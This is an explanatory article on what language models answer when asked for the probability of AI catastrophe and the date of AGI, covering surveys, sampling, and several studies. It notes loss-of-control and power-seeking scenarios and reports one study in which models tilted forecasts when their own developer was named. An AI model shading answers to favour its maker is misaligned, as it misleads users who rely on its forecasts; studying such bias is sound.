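# Asking language models for the probability of AI catastrophe and the date of AGI

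## What the question asks and how a language model produces a number

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. An AGI timeline is a forecast of the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published both kinds of estimate for years. Anyone can now also ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, for either estimate and may get a figure. The meaning of that figure depends on the event the question describes and on how the model generates text.

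### What counts as doom

People who quote a p(doom) often mean different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines the term as a best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. It adds that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, uses a still wider definition in its *List of p(doom) values*. That definition includes the death of a large part of the population from an AI-designed biological weapon, and social collapse after a large cyberattack. PauseAI also warns that many of the people on its list never gave a time limit.

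One person can have several such numbers. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* quotes the estimates of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He also estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in the same period. The events overlap because 11 of the 20 percentage points for most humans dying come from deaths in a takeover. The other 9 come from other causes, such as more destructive wars. Any of the three estimates could accurately be reported as Christiano's p(doom).

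The same problem affected the public argument of September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is higher, but it describes a vaguer event and has no deadline, so the two men may not disagree. Some of these numbers are also less precise than they appear. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess".

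The extent of disagreement about AI risk depends partly on which outcomes and what time period the question covers. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who worry about AI and forecasters who are sceptical. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the groups differed by roughly 20 percentage points on existential catastrophe, and neither moved much towards the other's view. The gap was about half as large when the question was whether AI would cause extinction, major population declines or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median on that question was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

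### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI vary at least as much. OpenAI's charter describes systems that perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead require a system to be at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage. They say the scale measures human-level AI and does not predict automation, so a system could score 100% and still not do most paid work.

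The date of AGI also depends on what counts as its arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, separates three moments: when a capable system first exists, when organisations use it widely, and when society measurably changes. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

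Some people think AGI already exists. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites speculation, including from Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, that some commercial models have reached a kind of AGI. More test results may not settle whether they have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Both sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. A question about the date of AGI that doesn't define the term therefore leaves the definition to whoever answers, and a model's reply may depend as much on that definition as on any expectation about progress.

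### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

One way around the vagueness is to give many people the same wording. The best-known attempt is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) described it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a preprint that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2025. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, later put the survey's general extinction question, word for word, to 241 language models.

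In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They reached 18,459 working addresses, offered a $50 reward, and received 2,778 responses (15%). To keep the survey short, they gave most questions only to random subsets of participants. The question on extinction had three versions, and each participant saw at most one. All three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures where people survive but permanently lose power over what happens to them.

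| Event in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Future AI advances cause such an outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

On the general version of the question, at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Both "5%" and "16%" are therefore fair summaries, though neither describes a consensus. Kauk examined the individual answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

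The group asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than the group asked about AI catastrophe in general. This is inconsistent, because human inability to control AI is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than the general event. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance differences between the randomly assigned groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The smaller 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Naming a cause seems to have raised people's estimates.

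Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which used a slightly modified version of the general question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The comparison with the researchers is rough, because the audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later, but the gap is still very large.

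Grace and colleagues do not present their results as a reliable guide to the truth. Their respondents know AI research but, as far as anyone knows, have no special skill at forecasting. The answers about dates are another reason for caution. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It gave a 50% chance that machines could do the same for every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

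### How a model arrives at a number

A language model produces a number by the same procedure it uses for every kind of text, whereas a researcher who fills in a survey may work from a theory of the risk, a gut feeling or a half-remembered article. The model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given a prompt, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. An answer such as "about 10%" takes a handful of these steps, and the procedure does not require a separate calculation of the risk from AI.

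Usually the software selects the token by sampling, that is, by a random draw in which likelier tokens come up more often. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest ones. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. Take an invented case. A model has written "The probability in per cent is", and at temperature 1 the next token is "10" with probability 60%, "5" with 30% and "20" with 10%. At temperature 0.5 those values become about 78%, 20% and 2%; at temperature 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, "10" comes up practically every time. So a low temperature can make an answer look firm when the model gave considerable weight to other numbers. The 60% in this example is the chance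 that the model writes "10" next, and has to be kept apart from the 10% risk of catastrophe that the finished sentence reports.

Training determines the scores. In the first stage, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text, which may well include essays on AI risk, interviews with AI researchers and reports of surveys like the one by Grace and colleagues. After this stage, the model tends to continue a text in the same voice. In post-training, developers train the model further on example conversations and ratings of its answers so that it behaves like an assistant. This can make the model more likely to give a direct number, add caveats to it, or decline to answer. Two developers who started from the same text could therefore end up with models that answer the same question about extinction quite differently.

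Many recent models can also write reasoning text before the final answer. Each token of that text becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. The final number may land near 5% if the reasoning mentions a survey median of 5%, or be much smaller if the reasoning multiplies guessed probabilities for several steps towards catastrophe. Users can often choose how much of this text the model may produce. A reported estimate therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the settings, and a second run with all three unchanged can still give a different number.

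Researchers can record three things from a language model. The stated probability is the number the model writes in its answer. The token probabilities, where the provider makes them available, show how much weight the model gave that number and the alternatives as it wrote. The sampled answer distribution is the spread of numbers from running the same prompt many times.

### Accuracy, stability and belief

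Forecasters normally learn how good they are by comparing their probabilities with what happened. If it rains on about one in ten of the days for which a forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't yet be checked this way because no such catastrophe has occurred. The general wording in the 2023 survey has no deadline, so it can never be settled as a "no". The version with a 100-year limit can't be settled as a "no" until 2123. Even then there would be only one outcome, and humanity's survival would be consistent with either a 5% or a 16% risk.

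The date question could in principle get an answer sooner, but it has none yet that everyone accepts. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a basic obstacle to judging anyone's record on AGI. They cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Forecasting platforms make scoring possible by setting concrete conditions for settling a question, but Sarma and colleagues think these conditions narrow what is being forecast and probably make the forecast dates earlier. A good record on short, well-specified questions also does not guarantee good judgment about AGI, whether the forecaster is a person or a language model.

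Researchers cannot yet check whether a model's number is accurate, but they can test whether it is stable by running the prompt again, rewording it or changing the settings. People's estimates can be very unstable. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

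A model's answer can be stable and correct without being the model's own view. A model that had memorised the survey's median would write 5% on every run, and that might be right, but the view would be that of the researchers who filled in the survey. Kauk notes that the question and published answers to it may have been in the models' training data, and lists among the study's limitations that "model outputs are not beliefs".

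## Probabilities that models give for an AI catastrophe

Kauk's November 2026 study appears to be the only systematic survey of a large number of language models on AI and extinction. Its main result is a median answer of 10%, and the answers varied far less than those of human researchers. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a detailed criticism yet, so readers have to judge the result mainly by his method.

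### The prompt and the models

Kauk took the general question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. It begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" and ends with the survey's wording on extinction and permanent disempowerment. After the question he asked each model for:

- its best estimate, as a number between 0 and 1 with as many decimal places as it needed
- a lower and an upper bound, chosen so that the model was 90% confident the probability lay between them
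- the most likely primary cause if the outcome occurred, from a list of four
- a justification of no more than 150 words.

Each model had to reply with only a JSON object, which is a set of labelled fields that a program can read. The labels were "probability", "lower_bound", "upper_bound", "cause" and "explanation".

The four causes come from a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. "Malicious use" is the deliberate use of AI to cause widespread harm, for instance with engineered pathogens. An "AI race" is competition that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. "Organizational risks" are accidents, leaks and thefts at the organisations that build AI. "Rogue AI" means people fail to control systems far more intelligent than themselves. The prompt briefly described each cause, in a random order on each call.

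The models came from OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to systems from many developers. Its catalogue had 452 entries on 5 November 2026. Kauk removed 108 duplicates and similar entries, read the descriptions of the other 344, and kept 249 general-purpose models. Most of the rest were specialised, for example in coding, role-play or image generation. He then excluded six models that never gave a valid answer and two whose developers he could not assign to a region. That left 241 models from 33 developers, of which 17 are in the United States, 13 in China and 3 elsewhere.

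On 6 November he ran the prompt five times on every model at every reasoning setting it offers. The models had no web access and no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company usually places before a user's message). He left temperature and the other sampling settings at the provider's defaults. The 3,330 calls cost about $35, and 96.7% of them produced a valid answer. He averaged the five runs before comparing results. The overall figures use one value per model, normally from its default reasoning setting.

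### A median of 10% and little disagreement

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' median probability was twice the researchers', but the models' mean was lower because almost no model gave a very high answer. The researchers' answers varied more, with a standard deviation five times larger than the models'.

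This comparison makes the models look slightly more alike than they are, because each model's value is an average of five runs, which reduces chance variation, while each researcher answered only once. Based on a rough calculation from the study's reliability figures, the standard deviation of single model answers is about 5.8 points. This is still only a quarter of the human figure, so averaging explains little of the difference.

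Models also resemble each other on questions that have nothing to do with AI. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared people and models on the same tasks measuring willingness to take risks. The people ranged from cautious to aggressive, and the models fell within a narrow part of that range. The paper suggests that post-training pushes models towards a limited range of behaviour. The close agreement around 10% may therefore reflect how developers train models in general, and it is weak evidence that the models all found the same convincing argument about AI.

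### Price, age, region and reasoning

Simple comparisons between groups of models can mislead. Chinese models, for example, might be cheaper or newer on average than American ones, and a difference between the two groups could come from price or age. Kauk therefore used a beta mixed model. This is a type of regression, a statistical method that estimates how an answer varies with one characteristic when the others stay the same. "Beta" refers to a family of distributions for values between 0 and 1, which suits probabilities. "Mixed" means that the regression also allows each developer, and each model within a developer, to have its own tendency towards high or low answers. It therefore doesn't treat ten similar models from one company as ten unrelated pieces of evidence. In a simplified notation, the equation is

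log(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u + v

where μ is the expected answer, the x's are characteristics such as price and release date, the β's measure their effects, u is the developer's own tendency and v is the model's.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 1.29 for a tenfold higher price means the odds in the answer are 1.29 times as high, which turns an estimate of 10% into about 12.5%. The last column below shows the same conversion for the other characteristics.

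| Difference between models or settings | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | An estimate of 10% becomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input price ten times higher | 1.29 (1.16–1.43) | 12.5% |
| Developer in China instead of the US | 1.25 (1.03–1.52) | 12.2% |
| Release one year later | 1.06 (0.92–1.22) | 10.5% |
| Weights open to download | 0.98 (0.83–1.17) | 9.8% |
| Context length ten times greater | 0.89 (0.72–1.10) | 9.0% |
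| No reasoning instead of medium | 1.05 (1.00–1.11) | 10.4% |
| Maximum reasoning instead of medium | 1.07 (0.99–1.15) | 10.6% |

Price has the clearest association with the probability a model gives for an AI catastrophe. For a model that is average in all other respects, the regression predicts an answer of 7.0% at an input price of $0.03 per million tokens and 13.2% at $16. The cheapest and most expensive real models may have answered differently.

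Kauk used price as a stand-in for capability because better models tend to cost more, but he calls it an imperfect one. Price also reflects a model's size, its running cost, competition and the seller's profit margin, and an old model can cost more than a newer one that outperforms it. The regression partly deals with this by adjusting for release date, but it includes no test of what the models can do. Expensive models may also give higher probabilities because they are often large, and a large model may retain more of what people have written about AI risk. The study cannot separate this effect from better judgment.

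Newer models agreed more closely than older ones but did not give higher estimates. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released on or after that date. In a separate regression, the spread shrank by about a third for each later year of release. The newer models also stated more uncertainty, giving higher upper bounds. However, the survey compared old and new models on a single day, and only repeated surveys could show how the typical answer changes over time. Half of the sample was less than nine months old, and the survey could not include models that OpenRouter no longer listed.

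The difference between regions is less certain than the difference by price. Chinese models gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, but a joint test across all three regions gave a P value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is stronger for the upper bounds, where the joint test gave a P value of 0.005. All the models answered in English, and a Chinese prompt might have produced a different gap.

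The reasoning setting barely changed the best estimate, but it did change the intervals. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper bound was 1.5 percentage points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher at maximum reasoning. This result is better supported than the one for price, because 168 models answered at two or more reasoning levels and each could be compared with itself. Kauk found much the same when he counted the reasoning tokens that models actually used. These are average effects, so more reasoning could still have raised some models' estimates and lowered others'.

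### Loss of control as the most likely cause

Loss of control over AI was the primary cause of catastrophe in 88% of answers at the default settings. An AI race was the primary cause in 10% and organisational failures in 1%, while malicious use rounded to zero. Of the 241 models, 221 gave loss of control as the primary cause in most of their runs.

The size of this majority depends partly on the choices available. The prompt's description of rogue AI mentions deception and power-seeking by systems that outthink people, which closely matches the best-known arguments about extinction. Its description of malicious use includes propaganda and surveillance, which are serious harms but unlikely to end the human species. The categories also overlap. If competition led companies to deploy a system that then escaped control, either "AI race" or "rogue AI" would be a defensible answer. The prompt included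 a note that the causes can interact and an instruction to pick the most important one, but dividing the same scenarios differently could have produced different shares.

Models emphasize misuse more when the question is framed differently. Business Insider asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok how AI could theoretically wipe out humanity. According to sofokleous10.gr's *How could Artificial Intelligence wipe out humanity?* (2026), all four said that many experts consider human misuse the more immediate threat. Gemini still ranked loss of control as the most likely catastrophic scenario. The two results are compatible because the most immediate threat need not be the most likely to cause extinction.

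### How the prompt may have shaped the answer

The 2023 researchers and the 241 models answered an identically worded question, but before giving a probability, the models had also received the list of causes, which included a detailed description of how people might lose control of AI.

The wording of the question may have affected the models' estimates. The researchers' median was 5% for the general question and 10% when the question named loss of control. The models received the general question with a description of loss of control, and their median was also 10%. This may be a coincidence, but Kauk didn't test a version without that description, so the study can't rule out that it raised the estimates. He ran a pilot with an earlier version of the prompt but left it out of the analysis.

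Asking for an interval may also have affected the spread. Some researchers answered 0%, which is easy when only one number is required. A model that also had to give lower and upper bounds may have been less likely to give an extreme estimate, since 0% leaves no room for a lower bound beneath it. Allowing as many decimal places as necessary works in the opposite direction, because it makes very small probabilities easier to express, and the combined effect of the two instructions is unknown.

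The question also had no deadline. One model may have answered for this century and another for the whole future, but the published figures present both answers as estimates of the same thing. A 100-year limit made little difference to the researchers' answers, but it is an open question whether the same would be true of models.

Kauk lists the use of a single English prompt as a limitation. Some evidence suggests that models give similar answers even when the wording changes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected open-ended answers from 42 models to 30 requests and several paraphrases of each. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity score of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to different paraphrases. But the score compares whole texts, and two paragraphs about AI risk can be nearly identical even if one gives a probability of 5% and the other 20%. A larger change to the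 task does seem to affect the estimate. When models in Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll*, an informal exercise, had to build their own mathematical model of the risk, the reported median was 21%.

### Why 241 models are not 241 opinions

The average of many guesses is often better than a single guess because errors cancel out, but this works only if the errors differ. The 33 developers in the survey contributed about seven models each on average, and models from the same company often share training data and methods. The regression accounts for this similarity when it estimates the effect of price or region. The median of 10% does not, because it counts every model once, which gives companies with more models more influence on the result.

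Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. As models improve, their remaining errors may become more alike, which could partly explain why the newer models in the extinction survey gave more similar answers.

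Language models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

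A standard formula shows what this would mean for a large group of models. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of ρ, their average carries as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.77, the result is about 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 5. The first figure is probably too pessimistic, because Spiro's measure counts a surprising outcome as an error by all models at once, and this raises the correlation. His questions were also about ordinary events, and no one can measure errors on the extinction question. Still, even the more generous assumption reduces 241 models to a handful of independent views.

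Models can also err in the same direction. All three of Spiro's models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If current models similarly overestimated the probability of AI extinction, a larger sample would make the median more precise but not more accurate.

Having language models play different people may not help either. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the closest related exercise, language models played several experts and estimated probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks. Their estimates differed from those of human experts by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. According to the paper, the estimates may have been this close partly because the simulated experts were less diverse than real ones.

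### Echoes of published estimates

Kauk doubts that the models judged the risk independently. He thinks their answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, which alignment training then shaped. As evidence, he notes that 18% of the explanations refer to surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters.

The 18% figure is a rough estimate of the share of answers that draw on published estimates, and the true share could be much lower or much higher. It comes from a search for single words, so it includes explanations that mention only that researchers are working on safety. It leaves out answers that relied on a published number without naming its source, as well as any references in the reasoning text, which he did not analyse.

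The figure of 10% is also common in writing about AI risk. It is the 2023 survey's median for loss of control and the lower end of Geoffrey Hinton's range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI responsible for roughly 10 percentage points. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll*, an informal survey of about 50 models, Grok 4 was instructed not to repeat other people's estimates. It gave an estimate of 10% and attributed a median of 10% to the 2023 survey, although the median for the general question was 5%.

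The models' answers are not exactly an average of what people have written. Their median matches neither the median nor the mean of the answers from researchers who were asked the same question. The answers also show little sign of influence from very low published estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists 0.38% for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and nearly all the models' answers were at least nine times as high. If the answers are based on published figures, they seem to reflect mainly those that people concerned about AI quote most often.

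The models also disagree less than human researchers do. If each run had been a random draw from the 1,321 researchers' answers, the averages of five runs would have had a standard deviation of about 10 points, more than twice the observed 4.6. The models' answers appear to cluster around a middle figure, and a reader who consulted several models could easily conclude that experts agree. Kauk also says that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among people.

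He also identifies two patterns that he thinks go beyond averaging. More expensive models give higher risk estimates, and longer reasoning raises the upper bound without changing the best estimate. Both patterns show that the answers are not a single memorised number, but neither requires special knowledge of AI. Larger models could have learned from more of the literature that warns about AI, and a longer text has room for more ways things could go wrong.

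Kauk raises the possibility that recent models base their estimates partly on knowledge of their own abilities. He says his data are consistent with this idea but do not show it, and he proposes two tests. Researchers could check whether stated risks rise with measured capabilities instead of price, which would be easy because he has published his data and code. They could also train a model without the published estimates and see whether it still answers 10%. The second test would be much harder because they would have to find and remove years of discussion about p(doom) from the training text, but it would directly test whether models echo published estimates.

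## Dates that models give for the arrival of AGI

Kauk asked models about extinction but not about the arrival of AGI, and no survey of similar size seems to have asked current models for a date. The evidence comes mainly from two smaller studies, published in 2024 and 2026. Both asked for the probability of AGI by a particular year, so anyone who wants a date has to calculate it.

### Why a date is harder to ask for

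A forecaster can answer a p(doom) question with one number, but a full forecast of AGI's timing is a curve, F(t), which gives the probability that AGI arrives by year t. The curve rises over time, for example from some chance by 2028 to a higher chance by 2040, and levels off below 100% if AGI might never arrive.

"When will AGI arrive?" is ambiguous because it could refer to the most likely year, the average date or the median, which is the year by which the probability reaches 50%. These can be decades apart. Researchers therefore usually choose between two formats:

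- A fixed-year question names a year and asks for the probability, for example the chance of AGI by the end of 2030.
- A fixed-probability question names a probability and asks for the year, for example the year by which AGI is 50% likely.

A fixed-year question asks for the probability that AGI will arrive by a given year. It always has an answer, even for someone who thinks AGI is impossible, but the answer gives only one point on the curve of probability over time. A fixed-probability question asks directly for a date, such as the median year, by which AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. Sometimes no such date exists, because someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will ever arrive has no median year and can only answer "never".

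Leaving out the possibility that AGI never arrives makes forecasts look earlier. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that AGI never arrives and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance that it comes by 2045. The overall probability of AGI by 2045 is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The overall median is the later year by which the probability of AGI, assuming it does arrive, reaches 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. Reporting 2045 as the median would be misleading without also reporting the 30% chance that AGI never arrives.

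The date also depends on how researchers combine answers. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online version of a 2016 book chapter, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". For the 50% level, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because a few very distant dates pull up a mean. A mean also has to leave out "never" answers, which a median can count as later than every year.

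### How format and wording moved experts' dates

The 2023 survey of AI researchers used both formats so that neither alone would bias the result. *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,714 participants answered the question about machines that outperform people at every task. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

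A gamma distribution spreads 100% of its probability over future years, so it gives "never" no probability. Participants also had to assume that scientific progress would continue. The survey's median of 2047 depends on both assumptions, although people usually quote it without mentioning them.

Sarma and colleagues say that framing can move the dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of AGI stays the same. This figure covers framing in general, so the choice between asking for the probability of AGI by a fixed year and asking for the year when it reaches a fixed probability may explain only part of the shift.

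The survey's much larger gap, almost 70 years between 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, came from asking about a different event. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time the economy would need to put the technology to use. That explanation doesn't fit the survey well, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. The occupation forecast was also less stable, moving 48 years from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023, while the forecast for all tasks moved only 13 years. A model trained on text about the survey could draw on either 2047 or 2116.

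### Sixteen models and AGI by 2030

Davide and colleagues asked 16 leading language models of July 2024, all since replaced by newer systems, for the probability of AGI by late 2030. They gave each one the current date and told it to act as a superforecaster, explain its reasoning, and base its estimate on a mathematical or statistical model.

The prompt described AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. It then listed three conditions, any one of which would count as AGI:

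- An AI system wins a journalism prize under a human pen name, without any human editing.
- An AI system discovers an unexpected cancer treatment while working with researchers who don't know that it is an AI.
- An AI agent runs a multinational company for a full financial year without human intervention, achieves record profits and introduces new sustainability practices.

The prompt also supplied a base rate of 1%, which may have acted as an anchor.

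| Estimate for late 2030 | Models |
|---|---|
| Above 30% | pplx-70b-online (47.6%), GPT-4o (45%), Yi-Large (38%) |
| 10% to 30% | Command-R+, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B (15% each), Gemini 1.5 Pro (12.5%), Mistral Large (12%) |
| Below 10% | GLM-4 (8%), Phi-3 Medium (6.3%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5.8%), DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Gemma 2 (5% each), DBRX (3.5%), Reka Core (3%) |

The median of these answers is 12.25% and the mean is 15.7%. The paper's abstract gives a median of 12.5% and attributes the highest figure, 47.6%, to GPT-4o, but the results table attributes it to pplx-70b-online, a model from the search company Perplexity. The table is probably right, because the calculations in the appendix use the same values.

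Replies from nine models described updating the 1% base rate with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, but their estimates ranged from 3% to 47.6%. The lowest estimate implies that the evidence is about three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it is not, and the highest implies that it is about 90 times as likely. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the base rate but does not supply it, so the estimates depended on the ratio each model chose.

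It is also unclear which event the models' probabilities refer to. Winning a journalism prize would have been enough, although it is a much narrower achievement than performing every intellectual task. A model that based its answer on the general description could reasonably give a lower probability than one that used the easiest of the three conditions. The wide range may partly reflect this difference.

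Davide and colleagues say the models' median estimate for 2030 is close to expert opinion, but they compare it with the 2023 survey's 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027. A straight line between the survey's 10% for 2027 and its 50% for 2047 gives 16% for 2030, so the models' median was somewhat below the experts' forecast. The definitions also differed, and Davide and colleagues acknowledge that a strict comparison would be inappropriate because models and experts received different instructions. Even so, they calculate an "expert score" for each model from the ratio of its 2030 estimate to the experts' 10% for 2027. An answer of 16% would therefore score lower than one of 12%, even though it is closer to the experts' forecast for 2030.

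### Turning a probability into a date

A probability for one year implies a median date only with an assumption about how the chance of AGI changes over time. The yearly hazard is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard has a constant value h, the probability of AGI within t years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 − h)^t

About 6.5 years lay between the date in the 2024 prompt and the end of 2030. For the median answer of 12.25%, the hazard is therefore

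h = 1 − (1 − 0.1225)^(1/6.5) ≈ 0.020

or about 2.0% a year. At that rate the probability reaches 50% after about 34.5 years, in 2059. The average arrival date on the same curve is 2074, and the most likely single year is the first one, from July 2024 to July 2025. All three dates follow from one forecast, which is why "when will AGI arrive?" needs a more precise wording.

The hazard may not be constant. It would rise if AI progress sped up or if the remaining obstacles fell one by one. It would fall if current methods stopped improving and investment dried up. For a changing hazard, the formula becomes

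F(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t))

where H(t) is the total hazard accumulated up to time t. Each curve in the table starts from a different hazard in 2024, chosen so that the probability by the end of 2030 is always 12.25%.

| Change in hazard per year | Probability by end of 2040 | Median date |
|---|---:|---:|
| Falls by 5% | 23% | none |
| Stays constant | 28% | 2059 |
| Rises by 10% | 44% | 2042 |
| Rises by 20% | 67% | 2038 |

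If the hazard falls by 5% a year, the probability that AGI has arrived never rises above 37%, so there is no median date. The same answer for 2030 is therefore compatible with AGI in the 2030s and with AGI probably never arriving. Asking each model for a second probability, for 2040, would have distinguished these cases much better than asking for a more exact figure for 2030.

The differences between models are just as large. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving stays constant until it does, Reka Core's 3% implies a median arrival date of about 2172, and pplx-70b-online's 47.6% implies 2031. These dates are calculated from the models' probabilities, and a model asked directly for its median year might have given a different one.

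### A more recent question about 2035

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Value Leakage*, a study of bias rather than AGI timelines. They asked three versions of Claude Opus, two GPT-5 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro how likely it is that AGI will arrive through large language models, built by any company, by about 2035. They used three wordings and ran each version of the prompt 1,000 times on every model.

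Every prompt quoted a post in which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, argued that they are not the way to AGI. In most versions, the post tagged an AI company. The tag should not matter to the forecast, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave probabilities about 3 percentage points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, the model's developer, than when it tagged another company. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave probabilities about 4 points lower when the post tagged Google. The GPT models showed no consistent difference.

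For one of the wordings, the median answer from Claude Opus 4.8 was 25% when the quoted post tagged companies other than Anthropic. This figure covers only AGI that comes from language models, so the model's probability of AGI by any route by 2035 must be at least as high. Every version of the prompt included a quoted post, which may also have lowered the estimate.

Restricting the question to language models can change the implied date of AGI considerably. In one published reasoning text, Claude Opus 4.8 put the chance of any AGI before 2035 at around 40–50% and gave a final answer of 30% for AGI through language models. Assuming a constant hazard from mid-2026, 40–50% implies a median between 2035 and 2038. A reader who mistook the 30% for the chance of any AGI would calculate 2043. Betley and colleagues drew this single run at random from those with above-median answers and an Anthropic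 tag, so it is weak evidence of the model's typical view.

### What human forecasters say

Human forecasts are useful for comparison, and models may also be repeating them. Sarma and colleagues collected the main ones in early 2026.

| Forecasters | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---:|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
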